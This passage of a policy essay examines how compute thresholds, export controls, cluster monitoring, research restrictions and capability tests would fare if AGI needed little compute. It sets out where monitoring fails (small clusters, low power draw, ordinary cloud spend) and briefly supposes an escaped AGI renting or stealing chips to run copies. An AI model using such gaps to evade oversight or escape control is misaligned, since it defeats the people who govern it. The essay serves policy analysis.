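So far, most of the pressure has been to raise thresholds. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. The Commission has already raised the lower threshold, from 10²² FLOP in its draft to 10²³ in the final guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary.

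Raising the compute threshold makes sense if the purpose is to pick out the few largest models. But as developers spend more on training, a regulator who wants to avoid burdening ordinary companies has to raise the threshold, while more efficient methods are a reason to lower it, and a single threshold can't do both.

A threshold low enough to catch a very efficient AGI would also catch a lot of ordinary research. A threshold below Byrnes's lowest estimate, 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would apply to HRM-Text, which took 10²¹ FLOP, and would be within about a factor of two of the compute used for the puzzle solver TRM. Officials would have to examine thousands of harmless projects, many of them run by students, to find a dangerous one.

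The draft treaty could change its thresholds much faster than the EU can. The head of its technical body could lower them immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China. A quick procedure helps when a new method appears suddenly, but it doesn't make a very low threshold easier to enforce.

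Its rules for medium-sized runs restrict methods as well as compute. A developer who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could therefore refuse a new learning algorithm even if the run was well under the cap. These rules would cover Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP if the developer declared the run, but they wouldn't apply below 10²² FLOP.

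The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts an AI's parameters, which it describes as the settings of a neural network. Someone could argue that a symbolic or probabilistic program has no such parameters and so never undergoes a training run, however much compute it uses. The treaty's general ban on developing superintelligence would still apply. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty aimed only at machine learning might encourage researchers to invent something outside its definitions.

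The treaty also sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before it. The drafters chose this cap because people have already downloaded many large models, and nobody can take them back. Converting an existing transformer into SpikingBrain took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below both this cap and the approval threshold, so a developer could have done it without seeking approval.

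Aguirre's proposal would close some gaps by adding the compute of any larger model that supplied training data to a new model's total. HRM-Text's total would then include part or all of the compute behind the models that wrote its worked answers. This would make it harder for developers to catch up with the leaders without crossing a threshold. It would not help with a new algorithm that learned from scratch, because there would be no larger model's compute to add.

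### Revenue tests

A revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties, however much compute they use. Legislators have a good reason to include one, since compliance costs a start-up much more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. A company that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP usually has large revenues as well.

The start-ups looking for new architectures don't fit this pattern. Flapping Airplanes had nothing on sale in October 2026, yet the $1 billion it raised that month would rent enough H100s to perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP in a year. That is well above California's compute threshold, but the company wouldn't count as a large developer without $500 million in revenue. If it found a method that needed far less compute, it wouldn't meet the compute threshold either.

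Removing the revenue test would bring such a company under the full California law only while it still needed very large training runs. Once training took a fifth of Grok 4's compute, removing the test would make no difference.

### Export controls

US export controls restrict chips based on performance, whatever the buyer plans to train. One measure is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824. The October 2023 rules restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more. Even the RTX 4090 gaming card was over the limit, and Nvidia began selling a slightly slower version in China.

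Controls of this kind can aim for absolute denial (keeping a rival from building a dangerous system at all) or relative advantage (keeping the rival behind). Efficiency gains defeat the first aim much sooner than the second.

Suppose a rival country can assemble 2,000 H100s for one project, while an American company has 160,000. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the rival about 20 years. After a hundredfold reduction in compute, it would take 72 days, and absolute denial would no longer work. The American company would still have 80 times as many chips, which it could use to train on more data or run far more copies of the resulting system. If one AGI runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Byrnes thinks, and memory isn't a limit, 160,000 chips could run 640,000 AGIs at human speed and 2,000 chips could run 8,000. That would give the company a very large advantage in research or industry,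 but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone from what the rival's 8,000 AGIs could do.

China has already done a training run of nearly that size. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the table's figure for a hundredfold reduction. If a new method made AGI possible with that much compute, export controls probably couldn't keep it out of China. Smaller and poorer countries might need a larger reduction before they could build it.

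Governments can also give up denial without any advance in algorithms. Gupta and Reddie describe how the US government issued worldwide chip quotas in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would withdraw them. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips, which compute about as fast as H100s, to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. An approved customer could easily get 16 of these chips. Gupta and Reddie think these policy reversals were possible because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so the debate turned into a negotiation about business and diplomacy. Their explanation is plausible, though a government that had defined the harm precisely could still have decided that the money mattered more.

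### Monitoring

Inspectors look for large clusters, so smaller training runs are harder for them to find. The revoked American executive order required cloud companies to report clusters with a speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak. A tenfold reduction from Grok 4's training compute would already put a run below that threshold, since a developer could finish it in 90 days with 16,000 H100s.

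A determined search could go much further. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At a hundredfold reduction, a 90-day run needs 1,600 chips, near the size they are unsure about. At a thousandfold reduction, it needs 160. At a ten-thousandfold reduction, it needs 16, which the treaty would let anyone own without supervision.

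The usual signs of AI training also become hard to tell from everyday activity. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars. Ansari notes that AI training can't be told from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and that nobody has measured how often monitoring power use would raise false alarms. Cloud companies would have a record of the rental, but a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would cost only about $190,000 at Sastry and colleagues' price, and many customers spend that much.

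Software can help identify AI training from the way chips behave. Ansari reports that such software recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten existing architectures when the computers' owners cooperated. Nobody can test whether it would recognise the training of an architecture that doesn't exist yet.

Governments could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, and Scher and colleagues suggest 8 H100s as a possible next step. That would double the time for a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP to about 180 days. But for a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to take even 90 days, the limit would have to be under two chips, and inspectors would need to account for nearly every data-centre chip in the world. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the drafters expect few private individuals to own that many.

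Home computers are the next step down from data-centre chips. Scher and colleagues say it's unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that trying would be morally undesirable. Aarne and Petrie think their scheme of tamper-resistant devices could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. That's sensible as long as those cards can't train anything dangerous. If they could, monitoring them would mean surveilling households, and most democracies would probably rather accept the risk.

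### Thresholds as a first filter

Some critics think compute is a poor measure of danger even for existing architectures. Sara Hooker, then a research leader at the AI company Cohere, wrote in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that how compute relates to risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones because their developers used better data and training methods. A model can also gain abilities after training, for example when someone connects it to a search engine. Hooker expected the thresholds governments had adopted to fail. If governments kept using thresholds, she wanted them to adjust the numbers over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

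Gupta and Reddie add two military examples. The first is Ukraine's armed forces, which use models with only millions of parameters, running on small computers about 14 times less powerful than one H200. The second is a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise the radars and missile equipment on American and allied warships. No threshold in the table would cover these systems. But they are narrow tools, and the people who wrote the thresholds were mostly concerned with general-purpose models. The examples show that AI can be dangerous on very little compute, but they aren't evidence about whether it can be generally intelligent on that little.

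Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the best single measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. It tends to rise with capability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts most developers. Heim and Koessler would have regulators use compute as a first filter, followed by tests and risk assessments, and not to decide which safety measures a model needs.

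Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect measure and that thresholds need updating, but they differ mainly on how well the filter works in the meantime. For language models, Heim and Koessler have a good case that it works well. The most capable new models have usually been among the largest, and a model that narrowly misses the threshold this year may well have a larger successor that crosses it.

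Missing an AGI that needed very little compute would be much worse. Regulators use the compute threshold to decide which models to test, so they might never test the one that mattered most. Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models, which is one way to follow Hooker's advice, would make this mistake more likely.

Testing every system for dangerous abilities would avoid the problem in principle, and Gupta and Reddie want regulators to rely on regularly updated tests. But testers need a finished system, and somebody has to bring it to them. Scher and colleagues say they would also prefer to regulate capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict before training what a new AI will be able to do.

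### What governments could not undo

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily each could be reversed. It rates new paradigms "almost impossible" to reverse, along with continued algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. It rates the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and failures in chip monitoring reversible. This ranking makes sense because officials can reinspect or disconnect a data centre, but they have no way to withdraw an algorithm that researchers already know.

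Barnett also thinks that a new paradigm could lead directly to dangerous models and make governments less willing to accept international inspections. He doesn't explain the second effect in detail, but one likely reason for it is that inspectors would have to visit many more sites, including military ones that governments want to keep closed.

His rating assumes a discovery has happened and doesn't estimate how likely one is. He considers new paradigms more speculative than ordinary progress, and discusses them in one sentence before turning to reasoning models. The treaty draft he co-wrote makes the stronger claim that other paradigms, if they worked, would probably need far less compute than deep learning. It offers no evidence for this claim, but acknowledges that the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

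The available numbers are very far apart. HRM-Text's architecture gave a gain of about 2, which wouldn't bring a run of Grok 4's size under any threshold in the table. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP is 25,000 times less than Grok 4 took. A run that small would fall below every enacted threshold, and only the draft treaty's approval rule would still apply.

Ordinary progress could make some of the same rules fail without a new paradigm. If compute requirements fell tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a 5,000-fold reduction would take a little under four years. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would see steady progress coming and could tell that their rules were becoming less effective. A sudden improvement would give them much less time to respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another reduction of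 that size would put a training run like Grok 4's below the California and New York thresholds. Barnett adds that there are no clear points of no return, so governments may not realize they are losing the ability to restrain AI until they have lost it. He therefore wants them to start tracking chips now, while training a leading model still takes a building full of them.

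## What funders and governments can do

A funder usually has to decide about an alternative architecture years before there is a training run to monitor. The harm a grant could do depends on how much it hastens the discovery of a low-compute route to AGI. Nobody can measure that, but a simple model shows which judgements matter most. Its numbers are all illustrative.

### How much sooner a grant brings the discovery

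Suppose that the chance of a discovery each year is proportional to the total effort people put into the search. If the expected wait at today's effort is *T* years, a grant that adds a fraction *f* to that effort shortens the wait to *T* ÷ (1 + *f*). The time saved is therefore

*T* × *f* ÷ (1 + *f*)

If the expected wait for a discovery is 10 years, a grant that increases research effort by 1% shortens the wait by about five weeks, and a 50% increase shortens it by more than three years. Both figures assume that the extra effort continues until somebody succeeds, but most grants end sooner. If the extra effort lasts *D* years, the reduction is the amount above multiplied by 1 − e^(−(1 + *f*)*D*/*T*), the chance that the discovery happens during the grant. Here *f* is the fractional increase in effort and *T* is the expected wait without the grant.

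| Effort the grant adds | Time saved if the effort lasts until the discovery | Time saved if it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 weeks | 9 days |
| 10% | 11 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 1.2 years |

The row that applies depends on who counts as searching. A $10 million grant is less than 0.4% of what three start-ups in the field have raised, so by that measure it would save two weeks at most. Byrnes would count only the people looking in the right place, and he thinks there are very few of them. If there are only twenty, a grant that pays for ten more would increase their number by 50%.

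The funder has to weigh how much sooner the project would bring AGI against the chance that it produces a safer design that developers adopt. Suppose each extra year before AGI lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, because safety researchers learn more in that year, and a safer design in general use would lower it by 20 points. A grant that brings AGI five weeks closer then raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.1 points, so it needs better than a 1-in-200 chance of getting a safer design into general use to reduce the risk overall. A grant that brings AGI 3.3 years closer needs better than a 1-in-6 chance.

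In the model, small grants are no easier to justify than large ones, because they are also less likely to succeed. A grantee who supplies a share *f* ÷ (1 + *f*) of all the effort has the same share of the chance of discovering a design first. That share multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out when the two are compared. This leaves a gain of *q* × 20 points and a loss of 10 years × 1 point, where *q* is the chance that the grantee's design, once discovered, would be safer and that developers would use it. A grant of any size is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is above 50%.

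The longer the expected wait, the higher *q* has to be, because an early discovery then loses more years. If the wait is 5 years, the short end of Byrnes's range, *q* has to exceed 25%. If it is 25 years, the long end, the lost time subtracts 25 points, more than the safer design could add back, so even a *q* of 100% wouldn't be enough.

People will disagree most about the value of a year's delay. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes considers what would change if neuroscientists worked out the cortex's algorithm later. Safety researchers would have more time, which he thinks is very good. AGI would also be more likely to come from some other kind of research, and it would arrive when chips are cheaper and when computer security and relations between countries are perhaps better or worse. These other effects don't sway him much either way. Someone who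 expects language models to reach AGI first anyway would put the value of a year's delay near zero, and under the model, almost any grant with a real chance of producing a safer design would then look worthwhile.

The model also counts all effort equally, although one unusually talented grantee might contribute more than everyone else. Talent increases the benefit and the harm together, so it makes the decision more important but doesn't change the answer. Publication does change the answer, because a partial insight that makes everyone's search 20% faster shortens the expected wait by 1.7 years without making the grantee any more likely to finish first. On the other hand, funding a researcher who would otherwise have joined a start-up with the same aim adds nothing to the total effort, and it gives the funder some say over what happens to the results.

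### Choosing projects by what they reveal

A project that can improve safety without making the discovery doesn't have to meet the 50% condition, and this is the best argument for choosing projects by the knowledge they produce. The general principle is differential technological development: holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that make people safer. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

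Applying the principle to the brain, Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem before the learning algorithms of the cortex, "ideally with a very long gap between them". If the learning algorithms were understood first, programmers would have an algorithm capable of AGI but wouldn't know how to give it something like compassion, even if they wanted to.

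In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes writes that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the parts of the brain that learn. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem, because it repeats one design, whereas they contain hundreds of circuits that each do something specific in their own way. If he is right on both points, the dangerous knowledge of how the brain learns will come first unless funders deliberately favour research into how it calculates rewards.

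Funders can choose among research tools as well as topics. Byrnes expects connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, to help only slightly in revealing how the cortex learns. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, much as a list of a network's parameters does, and gives only indirect evidence of the algorithm that produced it. Scientists have probably already published hundreds of thousands of papers on the cortex's structure, but in the hypothalamus they have mostly traced the circuits that matter for well-studied diseases, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. Cheap maps could fill in the rest. Byrnes would most like maps of human brains, since human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

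Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, and that the pieces of cortex mapped so far don't include the deep brain structures that would be useful for AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also allows a possible exception for mapping the brain's wiring without trying to reverse-engineer its learning algorithm.

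Mapping the brain's reward circuits could still reveal something about its learning algorithms. Byrnes says that researchers who study learning do care about a few tiny areas of the hypothalamus and brainstem that send signals directly to the learning parts of the brain, and a complete map would include those areas. It would reveal little compared with a funded search for the cortex's algorithm, but a funder who believed that only one or two clues were missing might worry about it.

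This line of research has started to produce results. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, tries to explain how genes can make a person care about a friend's suffering. This is hard to explain because the brain learns the concept of a friend during life, so the genome can't contain a label for it. Byrnes calls the answer "a sketch" in the subtitle, and it is far from a reward function that a programmer could use.

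Byrnes says this kind of planning means predicting complicated and deeply uncertain futures, and that the most anyone can hope for is to do better than chance. A funder also controls only its own money, so selective funding would not constrain a laboratory with other backers, such as Flourish.

### MIRI's closed programme

A funder who wants to support riskier research can ask the researchers to keep their results private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now argues for a worldwide halt to advanced AI, once ran a programme like this.

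MIRI's *2018 Update* describes a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning a replacement for gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the start. The new foundations were supposed to apply as broadly as gradient descent does, so a successful search would have produced a complete alternative architecture. MIRI wasn't trying to beat ordinary machine learning on computing efficiency, and it warned that its algorithms wouldn't be classifying cat pictures any time soon.

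MIRI decided to keep most results inside the organisation unless its leaders expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them, mainly because they couldn't tell in advance what an insight would lead to. Nate Soares, then the executive director, explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for every calculation, which shows how large the errors can be but doesn't speed anything up. If MIRI's work turned out like that, Soares thought it should be shared as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering methods that can. He thought that a theory of how to build controllable AI might have the same effect, possibly five or ten years after publication.

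The other reasons were about how people think. Researchers who worried about speeding up AI had been avoiding whole areas of thought that might have contained the ideas they needed. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything, because they could decide later whether an idea was safe to publish. They also saved the time it takes to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders.

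MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from visitors and persuade donors that the work was worth supporting. If it waited too long to publish a useful result, others would have less time to build on it, and someone might find it independently in the meantime. MIRI still thought that secrecy would speed up its research overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow for the time they thought was left. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the problem or a mistake in the theory. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the project, and the rest moved to new experiments. MIRI (2024) says it reduced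 its alignment research starting in late 2020 and 2021. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities, because it had less hope of a technical solution in time and had found the public more receptive than it expected.

The verdict was about the research itself, so it doesn't settle whether keeping research secret is a good idea. One feared drawback of secrecy, difficulty raising money, seems to have been manageable. MIRI had raised about $6.4 million in 2020 by the time of the announcement, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. But it had published for years before making its research private, and donors would probably be less trusting of a new group with no track record.

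The harm to other researchers is easier to see. Since outsiders don't know what MIRI tried, they can't work out which of Soares's three explanations is right, and another group could spend years repeating the same mistake. The programme also provides no evidence on whether secrecy keeps a dangerous algorithm from spreading, because as far as outsiders know, it never produced one.

Research meant to produce a safer design can't stay secret forever, because developers can't adopt a design they have never seen. MIRI planned to decide later whether to share each finding with the public, with other closed safety groups or with nobody. That might work for a method that only a few large companies could use, but a method that ran on a few chips would be much harder to share with those companies without it spreading further.

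A funder could still make private review before publication a condition of a grant. The condition would apply to a small laboratory only if it had accepted the funder's money, and many academics would refuse such a grant because they need publications to get their next job.

### Restricting research by law

Governments could impose on everyone the kind of restraint that MIRI chose for itself. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in 2025 would set a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research that makes the cap less effective. In Barnett's outline of the regime, the restricted research includes work that increases general-purpose AI capabilities and work on distributed training, which spreads one large training run over many small clusters. He wants the restrictions to be narrow so that people can keep developing AI that isn't dangerous.

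The drafters, quoted by Forethought, call such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary. Their draft would let anyone use 10²² FLOP without approval. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, as they assume, then in a little over four years that would be enough to do what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If requirements fall tenfold a year, this would happen in two years. Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

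Inspectors would find an idea much harder to detect than a data centre. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Researchers could avoid this by moving to a country that refused to cooperate. Countries might also hide research programmes, or refuse inspections of classified sites even if they had nothing to hide. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust, but those inspectors were looking for weapons, which they could count.

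Few people can currently advance the frontier of AI, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anybody noticing. This obstacle to secrecy would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Forethought thinks the ban is less necessary than the drafters believe, because a strict compute cap would already slow progress that depends on larger training runs. It also thinks research limits would work badly without a cap. Its example is a proposal called AI 2040, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Researchers doing runs that large could hardly overlook a method that depends on scale.

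That is a good argument about language models, but it doesn't cover an architecture that works on ten chips. A cap would not slow its discovery, because developing it wouldn't take a large training run. Below 10²² FLOP, only the draft's research restriction and its general ban on building superintelligence would apply.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments with toy models that discussing it is a waste of time, whether or not it would be a good idea. But he is describing today's politics. Barnett has in mind governments frightened enough to halt AI development together, and they might do things that now seem impossible.

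It would still have to decide which toy models to forbid. Most small experiments in machine learning are harmless, and the dangerous ones may look no different until they work. A ban on increasing "general-purpose capabilities" would also encourage the safety branding that Byrnes complains about. A list of people who can improve today's frontier models could easily leave out whoever discovers a very different approach.

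A research restriction would legally cover a small laboratory however little compute it used, which no compute threshold can do. In practice, it would mostly stop people from publishing and from advertising for staff and investors. That could slow the search considerably, since researchers build on one another's results. It would do much less to stop a handful of people who already had the main idea and were willing to break the law.

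### Duties on companies

Other rules apply to the developer regardless of the size of its training runs. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the company is a better target for regulation than the model. A compute threshold set for today's frontier soon covers much smaller firms. Some thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which were at the frontier but gained much of their ability after the main stage of training. Companies also change their models almost every week, and future systems may learn continuously, leaving no finished model to regulate.

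A duty on the company could cover everything it builds, including systems it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices. This approach suits brain-like AGI, which Byrnes expects to learn continually.

Ball's scheme would be voluntary for companies. The government would license and supervise private bodies, which would certify developers that met a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Several bodies could compete, and the government would have safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

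This arrangement gives a large company a good reason to join, but it offers little to a laboratory with no customers, since nobody is misusing its products. Ball himself says that AI capabilities spread quickly to small developers whose practices governments will find hard to see, and he aims for "a modicum of order" instead of complete control. Supervising the largest firms would at least give governments a preview of what many others will soon be able to do, but it would give them no preview of a new paradigm that started in a small laboratory.

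A legislature could write a compulsory version with a different trigger, such as how much money a company has raised or spent on research. This would cover Flapping Airplanes and its rivals, which the revenue tests in American state laws miss, but not a university group or a start-up with a few million dollars. A trigger based on activity could apply to anyone who tries to build a general learning system, even a team of five. But officials would have to find the team, and they would have the same trouble defining the activity as they would with a ban on research.

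### Tests and reports of capability

Rules based on capability apply however little compute an AI used. If it can design a pathogen or do independent research, its developer has to report it or stop. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, backed by outside audits, interviews with staff and possibly resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. He also warns that existing tests often miss important abilities, so governments would struggle to decide in advance which results should trigger action.

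Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI propose a broader plan called "radical optionality", which Jack Clark summarises in *Import AI 456*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the means to act quickly later. That includes reporting duties and auditors to check the reports, more technical staff at the British and American AI testing institutes, and better protection for model weights and secret algorithms. Governments could also pass rules that would take effect only if a specified event happened. The researchers think these powers are hard to abuse. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports their recommendations but doubts this, because a determined government can use a power more broadly than intended.

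Conditional rules could help governments respond to a sudden drop in the compute needed for AGI. For example, a law could let officials immediately require a developer to secure its code and delay publication if its system matched the leading language models on a broad set of tests after training with less than 10²² FLOP. Legislators would then debate the rule in advance rather than spend months on it after the discovery.

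A government institute could regularly compare new architectures with a well-tuned transformer, using equal compute and the same data. These tests might give the earliest available warning that AGI could need too little compute to govern. But every other laboratory could learn from published results which approach was worth copying, so the institute would probably have to keep its most important findings secret.

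All of this depends on a small laboratory coming forward or on somebody reporting it. Whistleblower protection may therefore be the most useful part of the plan, since an employee can notice a breakthrough even if it doesn't need unusual amounts of electricity or chips. The proposal covers employees of frontier companies, but a law limited to them would leave out employees of small laboratories. Extending it to every AI developer would cost very little, though it still wouldn't help if the whole team agreed to stay quiet, which is more likely when the team is small.

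### Preparing society

Better defences can reduce the damage from dangerous AI even if nobody has found the laboratory responsible. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, think that once many people can train dangerous models at home, the only lasting protection is for governments and large companies to have better AI than criminals do. Wiblin imagines "sentinel AIs" that constantly watch the internet and respond to attacks, with people far too slow to take part in the decisions. Both men find this prospect more terrifying than reassuring.

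Heim is a little more hopeful than Wiblin. He thinks the defenders' advantage might be decisive, because most people don't want to cause a disaster and a modest improvement in performance sometimes makes a large difference in what an AI can do. He accepts that this is speculation.

The plan relies on the performance effect to keep the largest organisations ahead. But if a small laboratory discovered a new paradigm and kept it secret, it could have a more capable system than the language models the government used for defence. The government would then need to obtain the new method before it could defend itself, and copying an AGI that nobody knew how to control would itself be dangerous.

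Some defences help regardless of who has the better AI. Attackers can't exploit a software flaw that engineers have already fixed, and the verified firewalls that ARIA's programme now favours would protect a power grid whether the attack came from a person, a language model or something new. These measures are worth paying for even if nobody ever finds a way to build AGI with little compute, so they are an easier choice for a funder than most of the research discussed above. They protect best against systems about as capable as skilled people, and nobody can promise that they would stop one far beyond human ability.

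Governments could also limit the harm from an AGI that needs little compute by making it harder to run many copies. Training might take only ten chips, but running a million copies would take many more, and Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. An AGI that escaped control, or an owner with bad intentions, would have to rent or steal those chips. Heim thinks data centres could notice the theft, because their computers are usually at least 80% busy and copies of a stolen program would displace paying customers' work. He would like operators to have "a big red off switch" for emergencies, although their business depends on keeping the computers running.

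Barnett's advice on chip sales would also help with this. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to use cloud services. If a laboratory rented its ten H100s, the cloud provider would have a record of the customer and could disconnect the machines. Neither measure would affect an AGI that ran on a gaming card at home, but both could limit the number of copies.

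If progress is more gradual, as Greenblatt suggests, governments could use the warning to repair important software and agree on who may shut down a data centre. If the discovery comes without warning, as Byrnes thinks possible, only defences already in place would help.
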